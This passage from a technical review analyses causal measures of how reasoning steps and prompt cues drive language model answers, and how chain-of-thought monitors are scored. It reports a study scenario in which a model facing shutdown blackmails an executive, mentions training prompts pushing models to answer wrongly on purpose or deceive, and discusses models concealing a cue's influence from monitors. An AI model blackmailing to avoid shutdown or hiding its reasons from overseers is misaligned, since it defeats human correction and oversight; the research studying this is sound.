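An experimenter can keep the text before a step and let the model continue from there again, instead of planting an error. The replacement is then something the model might well have written.

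In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared the final answers of 100 continuations that included it with those of 100 that started just before it. Because the model often writes the same thing again, they used only the continuations in the second set that began with a sentence of different meaning. They judged similarity of meaning automatically, by converting sentences into lists of numbers and comparing those lists. They defined a sentence's importance as the distance between the two distributions of final answers.

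By this measure, the most important sentences were those that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence, sentences that performed calculations ranked highest.

One trace shows why the two methods disagree. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal first, which eventually leads the model to 19. Accuracy jumps at sentence 13 when the model can continue reasoning, but not when it must answer immediately, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

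The filter for meaning would probably treat "4 × 12 = 48" and "4 × 12 = 46" as similar sentences, so the method seldom tests the effect of a wrong number. This may partly explain why calculations scored lower than plans. A step that the model almost always writes is also hard to test. If 95 of 100 new continuations begin with the same idea, the comparison depends on the other five.

The model may also return to the removed idea later. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally examine error correction, but some of them addressed it in a follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). It used a scenario in which a model facing shutdown learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. Resampling each sentence once made every type of sentence look about equally important to the model's decision to blackmail him. The researchers then resampled again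 wherever the removed idea came back. Plans now looked more important than other types of sentence, and statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect.

Repeated resampling is important because selecting only the runs where a plan never returned would favour runs that were already heading towards a different decision. But this resampling keeps an idea out of the whole remaining trace, so the comparison is no longer with one alternative step.

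Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that they wrote themselves or copied from other traces barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences sampled from the model at the point of insertion had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate a step's influence. But the sampled sentences also fitted what the model had just written, so they may have differed in content as well as origin. The advantage also didn't clearly extend to mathematics, where the model continued unaffected after 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of sampled ones.

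### Inserting contrary reasoning

A much larger change is to give the model a whole argument for another answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed such an argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue. They used 7,186 arguments across seven tasks, from programming to legal decisions. OpenAI's o3 wrote each one with a subtle flaw that led to a wrong answer. The researchers scored only cases where the argument opposed the conclusion the model had reached on its own.

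They count a model as faithful on a question if it meets three conditions:

- Its original reasoning and answer agree.
- After the insertion, its reasoning and answer still fit together, and if it departs from the inserted argument, it identifies what was wrong.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, including silent corrections, where the model abandoned the bad argument without identifying the flaw. The models were faithful in 24% of programming cases, 28% of mathematics cases and 70% of legal cases. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other.

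The 49.7% isn't the share of answers that were independent of the reasoning, because Han and colleagues also count a model as unfaithful if it reads the inserted argument, explains exactly what is wrong with it and returns to its original answer. Such a model meets the second condition but fails the third, since neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, and it is counted together with models that never read the argument. This may help explain the low scores in programming and mathematics, where flaws are easier to check. The test also can't give the PN of a step the model wrote, because the argument comes from another model and doesn't replace any particular step.

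### The text and what it says

A step can affect the answer without the model using the step's content. Every extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. A word can also act as a cue that changes how the model proceeds. Von Recum and colleagues inserted the start of an unrelated line of reasoning early in a logic problem, then added the word "Wait". Adding "Wait" raised the share of problems that models solved in most of their attempts by about 20 percentage points, although the word contains no information about the problem.

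To separate these explanations, an experimenter can combine a paraphrase, which changes the wording and keeps the content, with a small factual change, which does the opposite. Deletion and filler of the same length then show whether the extra computation matters. With invented rates for the reference answer, the clearest cases would look like this:

| What the model uses | Original | Paraphrase | Changed content | Filler | Deleted |
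|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the step says | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A cue in its wording | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The extra computation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The changed-content column assumes the model doesn't correct the change. If it does, the first row will look more like the third or fourth.

Paraphrases need checking too. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out that a rewrite meant to change only a trace's length must preserve its facts, operations and intermediate values. Preserving these isn't always enough, because a paraphrase can also change how confident the trace sounds. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace up to the edit, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 7%. The original model then continued in the same confident style,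 and its accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, including the planted errors.

A drop in accuracy after a paraphrase doesn't prove that the original wording carried a hidden message, because the paraphrase may have removed expressions of doubt that prompt the model to check its work. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) specifies paraphrases with the same meaning and about the same number of words. Requiring them to keep expressions of doubt would also be useful.

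### Behavioural dependence and stated support

An edit can show that a step mattered, but the trace may not present that step as a reason for what follows. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the influence of earlier steps with the reasons the trace presents. They have a language model mark each step's support, meaning a minimal set of earlier steps from which someone could derive it. In the shirt problem, the answer's support is lines 1 and 2. They then measure how well the original model predicts each step from the question alone, from the question and the marked support, and from the question and all the earlier text.

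This splits the model's dependence on earlier steps into two parts:

information from all earlier steps = information from the stated support + further information from the other steps

The unfaithfulness score is the last term divided by the total. If the earlier steps supply 2 bits of information about the next one and the support accounts for 1.6 of them, the score is 0.2.

To test the score, the researchers gave a model its own earlier answer, said an expert considered it correct, and told the model not to mention it. The answer's unfaithfulness score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set of math problems. When the researchers instead gave the model a secret outline of the solution, the score for the whole trace rose from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require combining several facts, but only from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH. The scores rose, as expected,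 but most of the increases were small, so the score probably can't reliably detect a hidden hint in a single trace.

The method measures dependence by leaving steps out, so it has the usual drawbacks of deletion. It also handles redundancy poorly, because the graph records only one minimal set of supporting steps. If a trace derives the same result twice, the graph may list only the first derivation. Any further information the model takes from the second then counts as unfaithful, even though the trace states it openly. Liu and colleagues also note that extracting the graph requires a highly capable model. The score measures how predictable each step is, so it doesn't give the chance that the answer would have changed.

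### More than two alternatives

PN and PNS can cover several replacements at once. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2024) defines a version of PNS for any number of treatments and outcomes. It is the probability that the same individual would have the outcome specified for each treatment. For a reasoning step, each treatment is a version of the step.

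This allows a more precise definition of relying on what a step says. The run should give the reference answer with the original and with a paraphrase, but not with the changed content. If p₁ to pₖ are the separate probabilities of the k outcomes we want, experiments alone give:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ PNS(k) ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₖ

When line 2 is kept, the model always answers 75 if line 1 is unchanged and fails to do so in 90% of runs with 46. Suppose it also answers 75 in 95% of runs with a paraphrase of line 1. These probabilities imply that between 85% and 90% of runs depend on the line's content but not its wording.

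PN requires a similar choice. When the model could rewrite the later text, deletion changed the answer in 5% of runs, and the numeric error changed it in 20%. The answer would therefore change under at least one of the two edits in 20% to 25% of runs, and under both in 0% to 5%. Anyone who reports that a step was "necessary" should state which of these they mean.

The range is often much wider. In an example from Li and Pearl, a cancer patient wants to know the chance that he would die after surgery, see no change after chemotherapy and be cured by radiation. In a trial, 71% of patients given surgery die, 61% of those given chemotherapy see no change and 63% of those given radiation are cured, yet the chance that all three outcomes hold for the same patient could be anything from 0 to 61%. Data on patients who chose their own treatment lower the upper limit to 9.9%.

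Better formulas can also narrow the range. In a marketing example with three drinks, Li and Pearl's method gives a range of 0.428 to 0.588, while *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* gives 0.509 to 0.588. But both examples rely on observational data, which can't narrow the range for a reasoning step once an experimenter has fixed all the text before it.

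## How has PNS been applied to reasoning steps so far?

Researchers have mainly used PNS on written reasoning to shorten it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xiangning Yu and colleagues, June 2025) estimates a PNS for each step of a trace and deletes the steps that score low. The traces became much shorter, and accuracy usually stayed about the same or improved. These results don't establish whether the score measures reliance, because a model may have used a step that it didn't need.

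### Earlier uses

Researchers used necessity and sufficiency to explain the outputs of other models before anyone used them to score reasoning steps. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) lists methods that score the input features of a classifier, the words of a text or the parts of a graph.

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) used PN and PS to test how well language models reason. One test asked models whether each number from 1 to 400 is divisible by 6, and then what the answer would be if the number were divisible by 3. Divisibility by 3 has a PN of 1, because a number that isn't divisible by 3 can't be divisible by 6. Its PS is 0.5, because half of the numbers that aren't divisible by 3 are even, and only those would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3. GPT-4's answers implied a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. The values for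 GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 did not match the true ones.

The calculation assumes monotonicity and uses the formula PN = (P(y) − S0) / P(x, y), which is very sensitive to mistakes in the model's answers. Only 16.5% of the numbers are multiples of 6. If a model wrongly answers yes to 5% of the hypothetical questions, the estimated PN falls from 1 to (0.165 − 0.05) / 0.165, or 0.70. At a 20% error rate, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a probability. González and Nori saw both effects when they added random errors to the true answers.

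Another of their problems violates monotonicity. It asks how M being even affects whether M + N + T is even. Switching M between odd and even always changes whether the sum is even, so PN and PS are both 1. But the sum is even half the time whether M is odd or even, so the formula gives 0 for both PN and PS.

These tests compare a model's answers with the facts of arithmetic and don't involve any step the model wrote. Yu and colleagues describe related work from 2024 in which Alihan Hüyük and others used PN and PS to evaluate models' causal reasoning as a whole and fine-tuned models to improve it.

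### Pruning a trace

Yu and colleagues want traces that are both sufficient and necessary. Asked to work out 99² + 99 + 1, a model could write a correct solution with redundant steps, or write only useful steps but stop before the answer. The ideal trace does neither. They adapt Pearl's quantities as follows:

- **PS** applies to a whole trace. It is the chance that the trace would have produced the correct answer in a case where another trace, possibly an empty one, had failed.
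- **PN** applies to one step of a successful trace. It is the chance that the answer would have been wrong if an incorrect step had taken its place and the model had rewritten everything after it.
- **PNS** is the chance that the original trace gives the correct answer and the altered trace does not.

Their algorithm works like this:

1. Check whether the trace leads to the known correct answer. If it does, set PS to 1. If not, stop.
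2. Take the first step and generate an alternative to it.
3. Have a model continue from the alternative k times, making sure that the new text differs in meaning from the original step and from what followed it.
4. Have a validation model score each continuation. The step's PNS is 1 minus the average score.
5. Keep the step if its PNS is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise delete it. Then repeat from step 2 for the next step of the trace.

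Suppose the validation model gives full marks to seven of ten continuations and no marks to the other three. The step's PNS is then 0.3, so with a threshold of 0.5 the algorithm deletes it.

Under the definitions, the replacement step should be incorrect, but the model is simply prompted to continue solving the problem. In one version, it is also instructed to write a step with a different meaning from the original. The replacements are therefore likely to be more like the newly sampled steps described earlier than like planted errors.

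### Shorter traces and better answers

On GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems, pruning shortened Qwen-2.5-72B's average trace from 113.8 tokens to 26.6, and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. On the harder MATH-500, the average trace fell from 281.8 tokens to 169.4, and accuracy rose from 82.6% to 87.4%. On AIME, the average trace barely shrank, from 531.3 tokens to 522.7, while accuracy rose from 16.7% to 23.3%.

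The algorithm as printed can't explain these gains in accuracy. It edits only traces that already reach the correct answer, so the wrong answers should stay wrong. Yu and colleagues also describe adding missing steps, which could repair a failed trace, but the algorithm has no such stage. Any repair that used the known answer would be weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, a follow-up that shares four authors with the first paper, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) also raised average PNS, from 0.41 to 0.88, by pruning DeepSeek-R1-style traces for ten questions. Some increase is guaranteed, because deleting the lowest scores raises the average. Chance can raise it further. Suppose every step has a true score of 0.4, and an experimenter estimates each score from five continuations and keeps the steps that score above 0.5. Nearly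 a third of the steps will survive by luck, with an average estimate of 0.66. To avoid this effect of chance, the experimenter would have to score the surviving steps again with new continuations.

Chen and colleagues have better evidence of redundancy in the checks that models write after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all of them for formatting. A second model, QwQ, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three correct answers to wrong ones.

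A fairer test of pruning is whether the shortened traces help with new problems. Yu and colleagues first used them as worked examples in prompts. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 47.6% to 54.8% and wrote about half as much, while Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. But the prompt also told the models to leave out unnecessary steps and to compare the long and short versions of each example, which may account for some of the difference.

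The fine-tuning experiment is cleaner. The researchers trained three small models on 1,229 traces, once with the traces unpruned and once with the same traces pruned. These were the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | Trained on unpruned traces | Trained on pruned traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4%, 77.2 steps | 81.6%, 54.7 steps | 78.2%, 33.1 steps |
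| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 84.6%, 77.4 steps | 82.8%, 52.4 steps | 91.7%, 36.3 steps |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8%, 62.1 steps | 59.8%, 65.8 steps | 86.7%, 28.7 steps |

Training on pruned traces always gave the shortest reasoning and never lowered accuracy here, although the first model was more accurate after training on unpruned traces. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, training on pruned traces cut the number of steps by 55% to 85% for all three models without changing their accuracy. After training on unpruned traces, they solved one or two fewer problems than before.

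No group was trained on traces that another method had shortened by the same amount, so we can't tell whether PNS chose the right steps or whether any sensible shortening would have worked. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for its own score, which also comes from interventions on steps. Deleting low-scoring steps generally preserved accuracy better than using the model's attention or entropy (a measure of its uncertainty) to choose which steps to delete. The advantage was largest when the researchers deleted a large share of the trace.

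Even with that control, better accuracy would not show that a model relies more on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that models rewarded only for correct answers often write reasoning that has little causal effect on those answers. Adding a separate reward for causal importance increased the number of intermediate steps the models used.

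### When the formula is exact

Let S1 be the rate of correct answers with the original trace, and S0 the rate after the replacement. Yu and colleagues prove that if the original trace always gives the correct answer, then PNS = 1 − S0. This agrees with the Tian-Pearl bounds, since the lower bound, S1 − S0, and the upper bound, the smaller of S1 and 1 − S0, both equal 1 − S0 when S1 is 1. They invoke exogeneity at a point in the proof where it isn't needed, because if the original trace always succeeds, the chance that both traces succeed is the chance that the altered one does.

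The paper presents this result as not requiring monotonicity. No separate assumption is needed, but the condition S1 = 1 already implies monotonicity, since there can't be any harmed runs if the original never fails.

A second lemma covers traces that sometimes fail and states that PNS = S1 − S0. This lemma does need to assume monotonicity, because without it S1 − S0 is only the lower bound on PNS.

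Yu and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that changing a step to an incorrect version can't turn a wrong final answer into a right one, but this can happen if the model checks its work. In the problem about shirts and hats, a model given the correct 48 might carry on, miscalculate the hats as 24 and answer £72. If it is given 46 instead, it might detect the error, recheck both lines and reach the correct answer of £75.

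The paper also claims that full sufficiency (PS = 1) is equivalent to perfect intervention (S1 = 1). Perfect intervention does imply full sufficiency, because a trace that always works must also work in the cases where another trace failed. But PS can be 1 even when S1 is below 1, because PS leaves out the cases where the other trace succeeded. For the earlier step with S1 = 0.6 and S0 = 0.5, PS is 1 if there are as many harmed runs as possible, yet 40% of runs with the step fail.

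To close this gap, the proof assumes that a correct trace succeeds wherever the alternative would have. This is monotonicity again, since it rules out harmed runs, but the theorem doesn't list it as a condition.

The first stage of the algorithm avoids this problem by checking whether the trace gives the correct answer, which tests S1 even though the paper labels it PS. But one success doesn't show that S1 is 1. A trace with S1 = 0.8 passes four times out of five, and the algorithm then reports 1 − S0. If S0 is 0.5, it reports 0.5, the highest value that PNS could have. If a trace with S1 = 0.4 and S0 = 0.3 passes, the algorithm reports 0.7, although PNS can't be above 0.4.

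### Credit for a lucky continuation

S1 may often be close to 1, because a finished trace usually states the answer. But the comparison changes much more than the step being tested, because the original trace keeps all of its later steps while the altered trace gets new ones.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of attempts and always begins with a remark that has no effect on what follows. In one successful attempt, the finished trace contains the answer, so S1 is 1. An experimenter replaces the opening remark and generates 100 continuations, of which 25 succeed. The algorithm therefore gives the remark a PNS of 0.75. But 25 of 100 continuations would also have succeeded if the experimenter had kept the remark and regenerated only what came after it.

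The 0.75 is the correct chance of losing the answer after replacing both the remark and all of the successful reasoning that followed, but it doesn't isolate the remark's effect. Independent draws caused the same problem for an ignored step, though it is more severe here. With independent draws in both groups, the remark's PNS would be 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19.

The remedy is to continue from the original step as well, as Bogdan and colleagues did. S1 and S0 would then both be 0.25, the average effect would be zero, and PNS would lie between 0 and 0.25. This comparison is fairer, but the formula no longer gives an exact value because S1 is not 1.

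The error grows with the difficulty of the problem because new continuations fail more often, regardless of the step's content. This may partly explain why Qwen-2.5-72B's traces shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on GSM-8k but only from 12.5 to 12.3 on AIME. Another, simpler explanation is that the model got only 16.7% of the AIME problems right, and the algorithm as printed does not change unsuccessful traces.

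The requirement that new text differ in meaning from the original step and what followed it could raise scores further. Read literally, this rule would reject any continuation that returns to the original calculation, and such continuations are probably among the most likely to succeed. The rule can't apply fully to the ending, because two correct solutions must reach the same answer.

### The correct answer and the model's own answer

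Yu and colleagues ask whether a step helps to reach the correct answer, whereas reliance concerns the answer the model actually gave. Their algorithm stops if the trace leads to a wrong answer, so an overseer investigating a mistake or a harmful decision would get no score. An experimenter could easily change this by replacing the correct answer with the model's own answer throughout.

The validation model is harder to justify in a test of reliance. Yu and colleagues use it to check a continuation's coherence and logical integrity as well as its final answer, so the score mixes the step's effect on the answer with its effect on the quality of the explanation. If eight of ten continuations reach the original answer but the validator rejects three of those eight for poor reasoning, the estimated PNS is 0.5, although the answer changed in only two.

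The two versions also sometimes come from different models. In the setting the paper calls "external", QwQ wrote the original traces and Qwen-2.5-72B wrote the continuations. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the continuations. The result in these cases partly measures whether the second model needs the step. The second model may need a step that the first did not, or the reverse.

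These choices make more sense for pruning, where the aim is a short, correct and readable solution that another model can learn from. Someone who wants to shorten a trace doesn't need to know whether the model that wrote it used a particular line, as long as the solution works without that line.

### When a wrong answer beats no answer

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) used probabilities of causation without assuming monotonicity. They tested 12 models that take images or video as well as text. Each of their ten tasks breaks down into smaller questions. To add up some dice, for example, a model has to find each die, recognise its top face and count the dots. For each smaller question, the prompt included the right answer, a wrong answer or no answer.

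Hu and colleagues' N-Score and S-Score are the lower bounds on PN and PS given earlier. They don't calculate the upper bounds, but we can do so from their rates. In a task about putting several views in chronological order, supplying the answer to one smaller question raised accuracy from 27% to 65%. The S-Score is (0.65 − 0.27) / 0.73, or 0.52. The upper bound is 0.65 / 0.73, so PS lies between 0.52 and 0.89.

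The two scores use different contexts, much like the two effects in the True-Thinking Score, but the researchers report them separately. When the N-Score compares a right answer with none, the other smaller questions also have right answers. The S-Score leaves the others unanswered. Together, the scores distinguish backups from answers the model can't do without. In a task about counting musical notes, omitting one perception answer while the others were present turned only 4% to 16% of successes into failures. Supplying one of them alone fixed 51% to 59% of failures. Replacing one with a wrong answer, rather than omitting it, turned 27% to 73% of successes into failures.

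The evidence against monotonicity comes from supplying all the smaller answers at once. This table gives average accuracy by type of question:

| Type of question | No answers supplied | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.590 | 0.446 | 0.796 |
| Spatial | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.671 |
| Temporal | 0.460 | 0.414 | 0.614 |
| Cognitive | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.721 |

On cognitive questions, which involve counting, arithmetic, causes or several stages of reasoning, 10 of the 12 models did better with wrong answers than with none. The average gain was small, but the gain was larger in a task where a model had to follow movement rules through a long sequence. From about the fourteenth stage of that task, wrong earlier answers raised accuracy on the next action by 0.30, about as much as right ones did.

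The benefit may come from the questions that accompany the answers. A list of smaller questions shows a model how to divide the task, even if every answer is wrong. Hu and colleagues tested this with two models by supplying the questions alone, which raised overall accuracy from 0.53 to 0.58. Right answers in text form raised it to 0.71. The questions could therefore explain an effect as small as the average gain on cognitive tasks. Wrong numbers may also have helped a little because the researchers chose them close to the right ones, for instance within 2 of a true value of 5.

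Deletion is a risky baseline for a wrong step in a reasoning trace. The model may have used a faulty calculation to decide what to work out next, so deleting it could make the model do worse. If we assume that a wrong step never helps, we would miss some of the runs in which it did.

The finding doesn't directly refute Yu and colleagues' assumption, which concerns right steps compared with wrong ones. Right answers did better than wrong answers on average in every row of the table, which is consistent with monotonicity but can't establish it. The answers also came from the prompt, so the experiment shows how models use information they are given. A model may treat its own writing differently.

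### Ranges for single steps

A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that reports both lower and upper bounds on PN or PNS for individual written steps. Some newer work reports a different kind of interval. In a preliminary test on reasoning traces, *ICE* (2026) removes steps or shows the model only some of them, compares the results with those for random selections, and calculates confidence intervals by resampling the data.

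Adding runs narrows the confidence interval for the average effect, but not the range of possible PNS values. With S1 at 0.8, S0 at 0.5 and 10,000 runs in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect is about 0.29 to 0.31, but PNS can still be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. A report on a single step would ideally give both kinds of uncertainty, since the bounds on PNS depend on estimated rates.

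An experimenter who already has S1 and S0 for the same step can calculate the bounds without extra runs. The 100 continuations with and without each sentence in *Thought Anchors* could supply them, although some sentences have very few usable replacements. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* samples only five completions when it measures the necessity and sufficiency of groups of steps. With five samples, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.22, so random error could easily exceed the gap between the bounds.

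Other researchers use necessity scores as training rewards, where a single number is more convenient than a range. *PAPO-VLA* (2026) trains models to control robots. It scores a planned action by how much the expected reward falls after a small change to the action, and counts any rise as zero. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this score is the lower bound on PNS.

*Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) tries a similar reward for models that reason about video. It removes a step, along with any steps that depend on it, and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. That probability comes from a frozen earlier version of the model, so the reward reflects how much that version's answer depended on the step, which may differ for the model in training. Adding this reward and two others raised the model's accuracy in locating the evidence by 0.017 on a scale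 from 0 to 1, while repeating the ordinary training with a different random seed changed it by 0.015. The study found no consistent benefit, but two or three seeds were too few to rule out a small one.

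## What do bounds show about whether a trace reveals the cause of an answer?

The cause of an answer may be in the prompt instead of in a written step. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favours (B), and the model picks (B). A monitor then reads the trace for signs of the note's influence. It should get credit for finding them only if the note changed the answer in that run. As with PNS, separate runs with and without the note don't show in which runs this happened.

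### Two arms and a monitor

OpenAI introduced a set of tests for monitorability in December 2025. Some of them, the intervention evaluations, work like this:

1. Choose a problem, a cue to add to the prompt (such as the professor's note) and a target outcome (such as answering (B)).
2. Run the model many times without the cue, which is the control arm, and many times with it, which is the intervention arm.
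3. Record how often the target outcome occurs in each arm. Call the rate p0 without the cue and p1 with it.
4. Have a monitor, usually another language model, read each trace and flag it if it shows that the cue influenced the outcome.

These rates are S1 and S0 with the cue in place of the step. Exogeneity holds because the experimenter decides which runs get the cue.

A monitor that flagged every trace would never miss an influence, so the score also has to penalise false alarms. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, give OpenAI's formula as:

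g-mean² = sensitivity × √(specificity with the cue × specificity without it)

Sensitivity is based on how often the monitor flags traces with the target outcome in the intervention arm. Specificity is the share of all other traces that it doesn't flag, including every trace in the control arm.

The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that a product of this kind separates the quality of monitoring from how often the model misbehaves, whereas F1, a more common measure of accuracy, mixes them. For example, a monitor might catch 80% of bad runs and clear 90% of good ones. Its F1 would be 0.84 if half of all runs were bad and 0.43 if 5% were, but the product of 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.72 in both cases.

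### The share of answers due to the cue

OpenAI doesn't use the plain detection rate as its sensitivity, because the model would have given some of the target answers without the cue. It first calculates:

R = (p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose the model answers (B) in 80% of runs with the note and 40% without it. R is then 0.5, because half of the (B) answers with the note are beyond what the model would have given without it. The score, called minimal-criterion sensitivity, is the observed detection rate divided by R, capped at 1. A monitor that flags 60% of the (B) answers gets 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, so it receives the maximum score of 1.

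R is the excess risk ratio that epidemiologists use, so it is the lower bound on PN. The exact relationship is:

PN = R + harmed share / p1

A run is harmed here if the model would have chosen (B) without the note but avoids it when the note is present, perhaps because it suspects a trick. With these rates, up to 20% of runs could be harmed, so PN lies between 0.5 and 0.75. R equals PN only if no runs are harmed, a condition called monotonicity.

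Even if PN is exactly 0.5, the monitor's perfect score may be wrong. It flagged enough (B) answers to cover all those the note caused, but it may have flagged ones the note didn't cause.

### Causal recall

Fu and colleagues define causal recall as the monitor's detection rate among the outcomes that the cue caused:

causal recall = P(Z(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0)

Z(1) = 1 means that the monitor flags the trace written with the cue. PNS is the share of cases that meet the condition after the bar, and causal recall is the share of those cases in which the monitor flags that trace.

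Now take 100 runs with the note, 80 of which end in (B). The monitor flags 60% of those 80, or 48. If no runs are harmed, the note caused 40 of the 80 answers and the other 40 would have been (B) anyway. The 48 flags can fall in different places:

| | Flagged among the 40 caused | Flagged among the other 40 | Causal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 40 | 8 | 1 |
| Least favourable | 8 | 40 | 0.2 |

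With D for the observed detection rate, the general bounds are:

max(0, (D + R − 1) / R) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, D / R)

The upper limit is OpenAI's minimal-criterion sensitivity. The original score therefore rests on the assumption that as many flags as possible belong to answers the cue caused. Guan, Xie and Baker derived equivalent bounds in *Beyond g-mean²*, which OpenAI released on October 20, 2026. Fu and colleagues report that they worked independently and had published code for the lower bound six days earlier.

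The bounds hold even if some runs are harmed. To see why, let π be the true PN, the share of target answers that the cue caused, and let r be the detection rate among the rest. The observed rate is a weighted average:

D = π × causal recall + (1 − π) × r

Setting r to 0 gives the upper limit on causal recall, and setting it to 1 gives the lower limit. The limits are furthest apart when π equals R, its smallest possible value. If 20 of the 100 runs are harmed, the note caused 60 of the 80 answers. At least 28 of the 48 flags must then fall on those 60, so causal recall lies between 0.47 and 0.8.

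Assuming monotonicity therefore doesn't help here. It fixes PN at 0.5, but causal recall could still be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 because we don't know which answers the monitor flagged. Fu and colleagues prove that every value in this range is compatible with the data if there is no restriction on how the outcomes and the monitor's judgements are related.

Knowing more about the monitor could narrow the range. If the monitor is at least as likely to flag an answer that the note caused as one that the note didn't cause, causal recall can't be below the observed rate of 0.6. This assumption seems reasonable for an honest model, since a note that changed the answer should leave more evidence in the trace. But it would fail for a model that mentions the professor freely when it would have given the same answer anyway and leaves the professor out when the note is decisive, which is the behavior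 that worries an overseer.

### When the range closes

If p0 is 0, the model never gives the target answer without the cue. The cue therefore caused every target answer in the intervention arm, so R is 1 and causal recall equals the observed detection rate.

When p0 is small, the bounds on causal recall are close together. The distance between them is p0 / (p1 − p0), as long as neither reaches 0 or 1. If the model chose (B) in only 5% of runs without the note, and p1 and D stayed at 0.8 and 0.6, causal recall would lie between 0.57 and 0.64. An experimenter can often make p0 small by using a cue that points to an answer the model seldom gives. The result then applies only to cues of that kind, and a model may mention a hint less often when it points to an answer the model would be more likely to give anyway.

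Causal recall also leaves out runs in which the model used the cue but would have reached the same answer without it. Fu and colleagues give an example where a model follows a correct hint 80% of the time and would find the answer by itself 25% of the time, independently of whether it follows the hint. The hint changes the outcome in 60% of runs. In another 20%, the model follows the hint to an answer it would have found anyway. Checking whether the trace discloses every use of the hint therefore requires a different measure.

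This also means that the lower limit can be below 1 even for an ideal monitor. A monitor that flagged exactly the runs in which the model followed the hint would have a causal recall of 1 but a lower limit of 0.92.

As with a step, an experimenter who controls the sampler could instead observe both outcomes by reusing the random draws. Fu and colleagues add that setting the same seed doesn't guarantee that both runs use the same random draws.

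### Training a model to disclose the cue

Fu and colleagues used both limits to test whether training can make traces more revealing. Their training prompts added relevant facts, suggested answers, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose or an incentive to deceive. They trained three open models with each of three methods:

- **Supervised training.** A copy of the model gets private guidance to describe how it uses or rejects the added material. The model then learns from that copy's traces without seeing the guidance.
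- **Reinforcement learning.** A judge model checks whether the answer meets the target and, separately, whether the trace gives the cue as the reason. The reward is +4 if both are true, −2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.
- **Self-distillation.** The model writes its own traces, and a frozen copy with the private guidance scores them token by token. The model learns to match a mixture of the copy's predictions with and without the guidance.

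Three monitors then read the traces on twelve tasks, which gave 27 combinations of model, method and monitor. Fu and colleagues multiplied each limit on causal recall by the monitor's specificity in the intervention arm. The score based on the upper limit rose in all 27 combinations, and the score based on the lower limit rose in 26. The 27 combinations amount to fewer than 27 independent tests, because the three monitors read the same traces from only nine trained models, and each training run used the same random seed.

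A rise in both scores doesn't establish that causal recall rose, because the true value could move from the top of one range to the bottom of the next. Stronger evidence would be a lower score after training that exceeds the upper score before it. These three combinations show how much the results vary, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and method | Monitor | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
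| Mistral Small 3.2, reinforcement learning | GPT-OSS-120B | 36.6 to 45.8 | 61.6 to 76.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reinforcement learning | GPT-OSS-120B | 68.3 to 73.5 | 68.4 to 74.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, self-distillation | Llama3.3-70B | 39.9 to 48.1 | 39.7 to 50.9 |

The first row is the only one whose ranges don't overlap. Of the 27 combinations, 14 have ranges that don't overlap, though in four of those the gap is less than a point. Ignoring sampling error, the product of causal recall and specificity must have risen on average in those 14.

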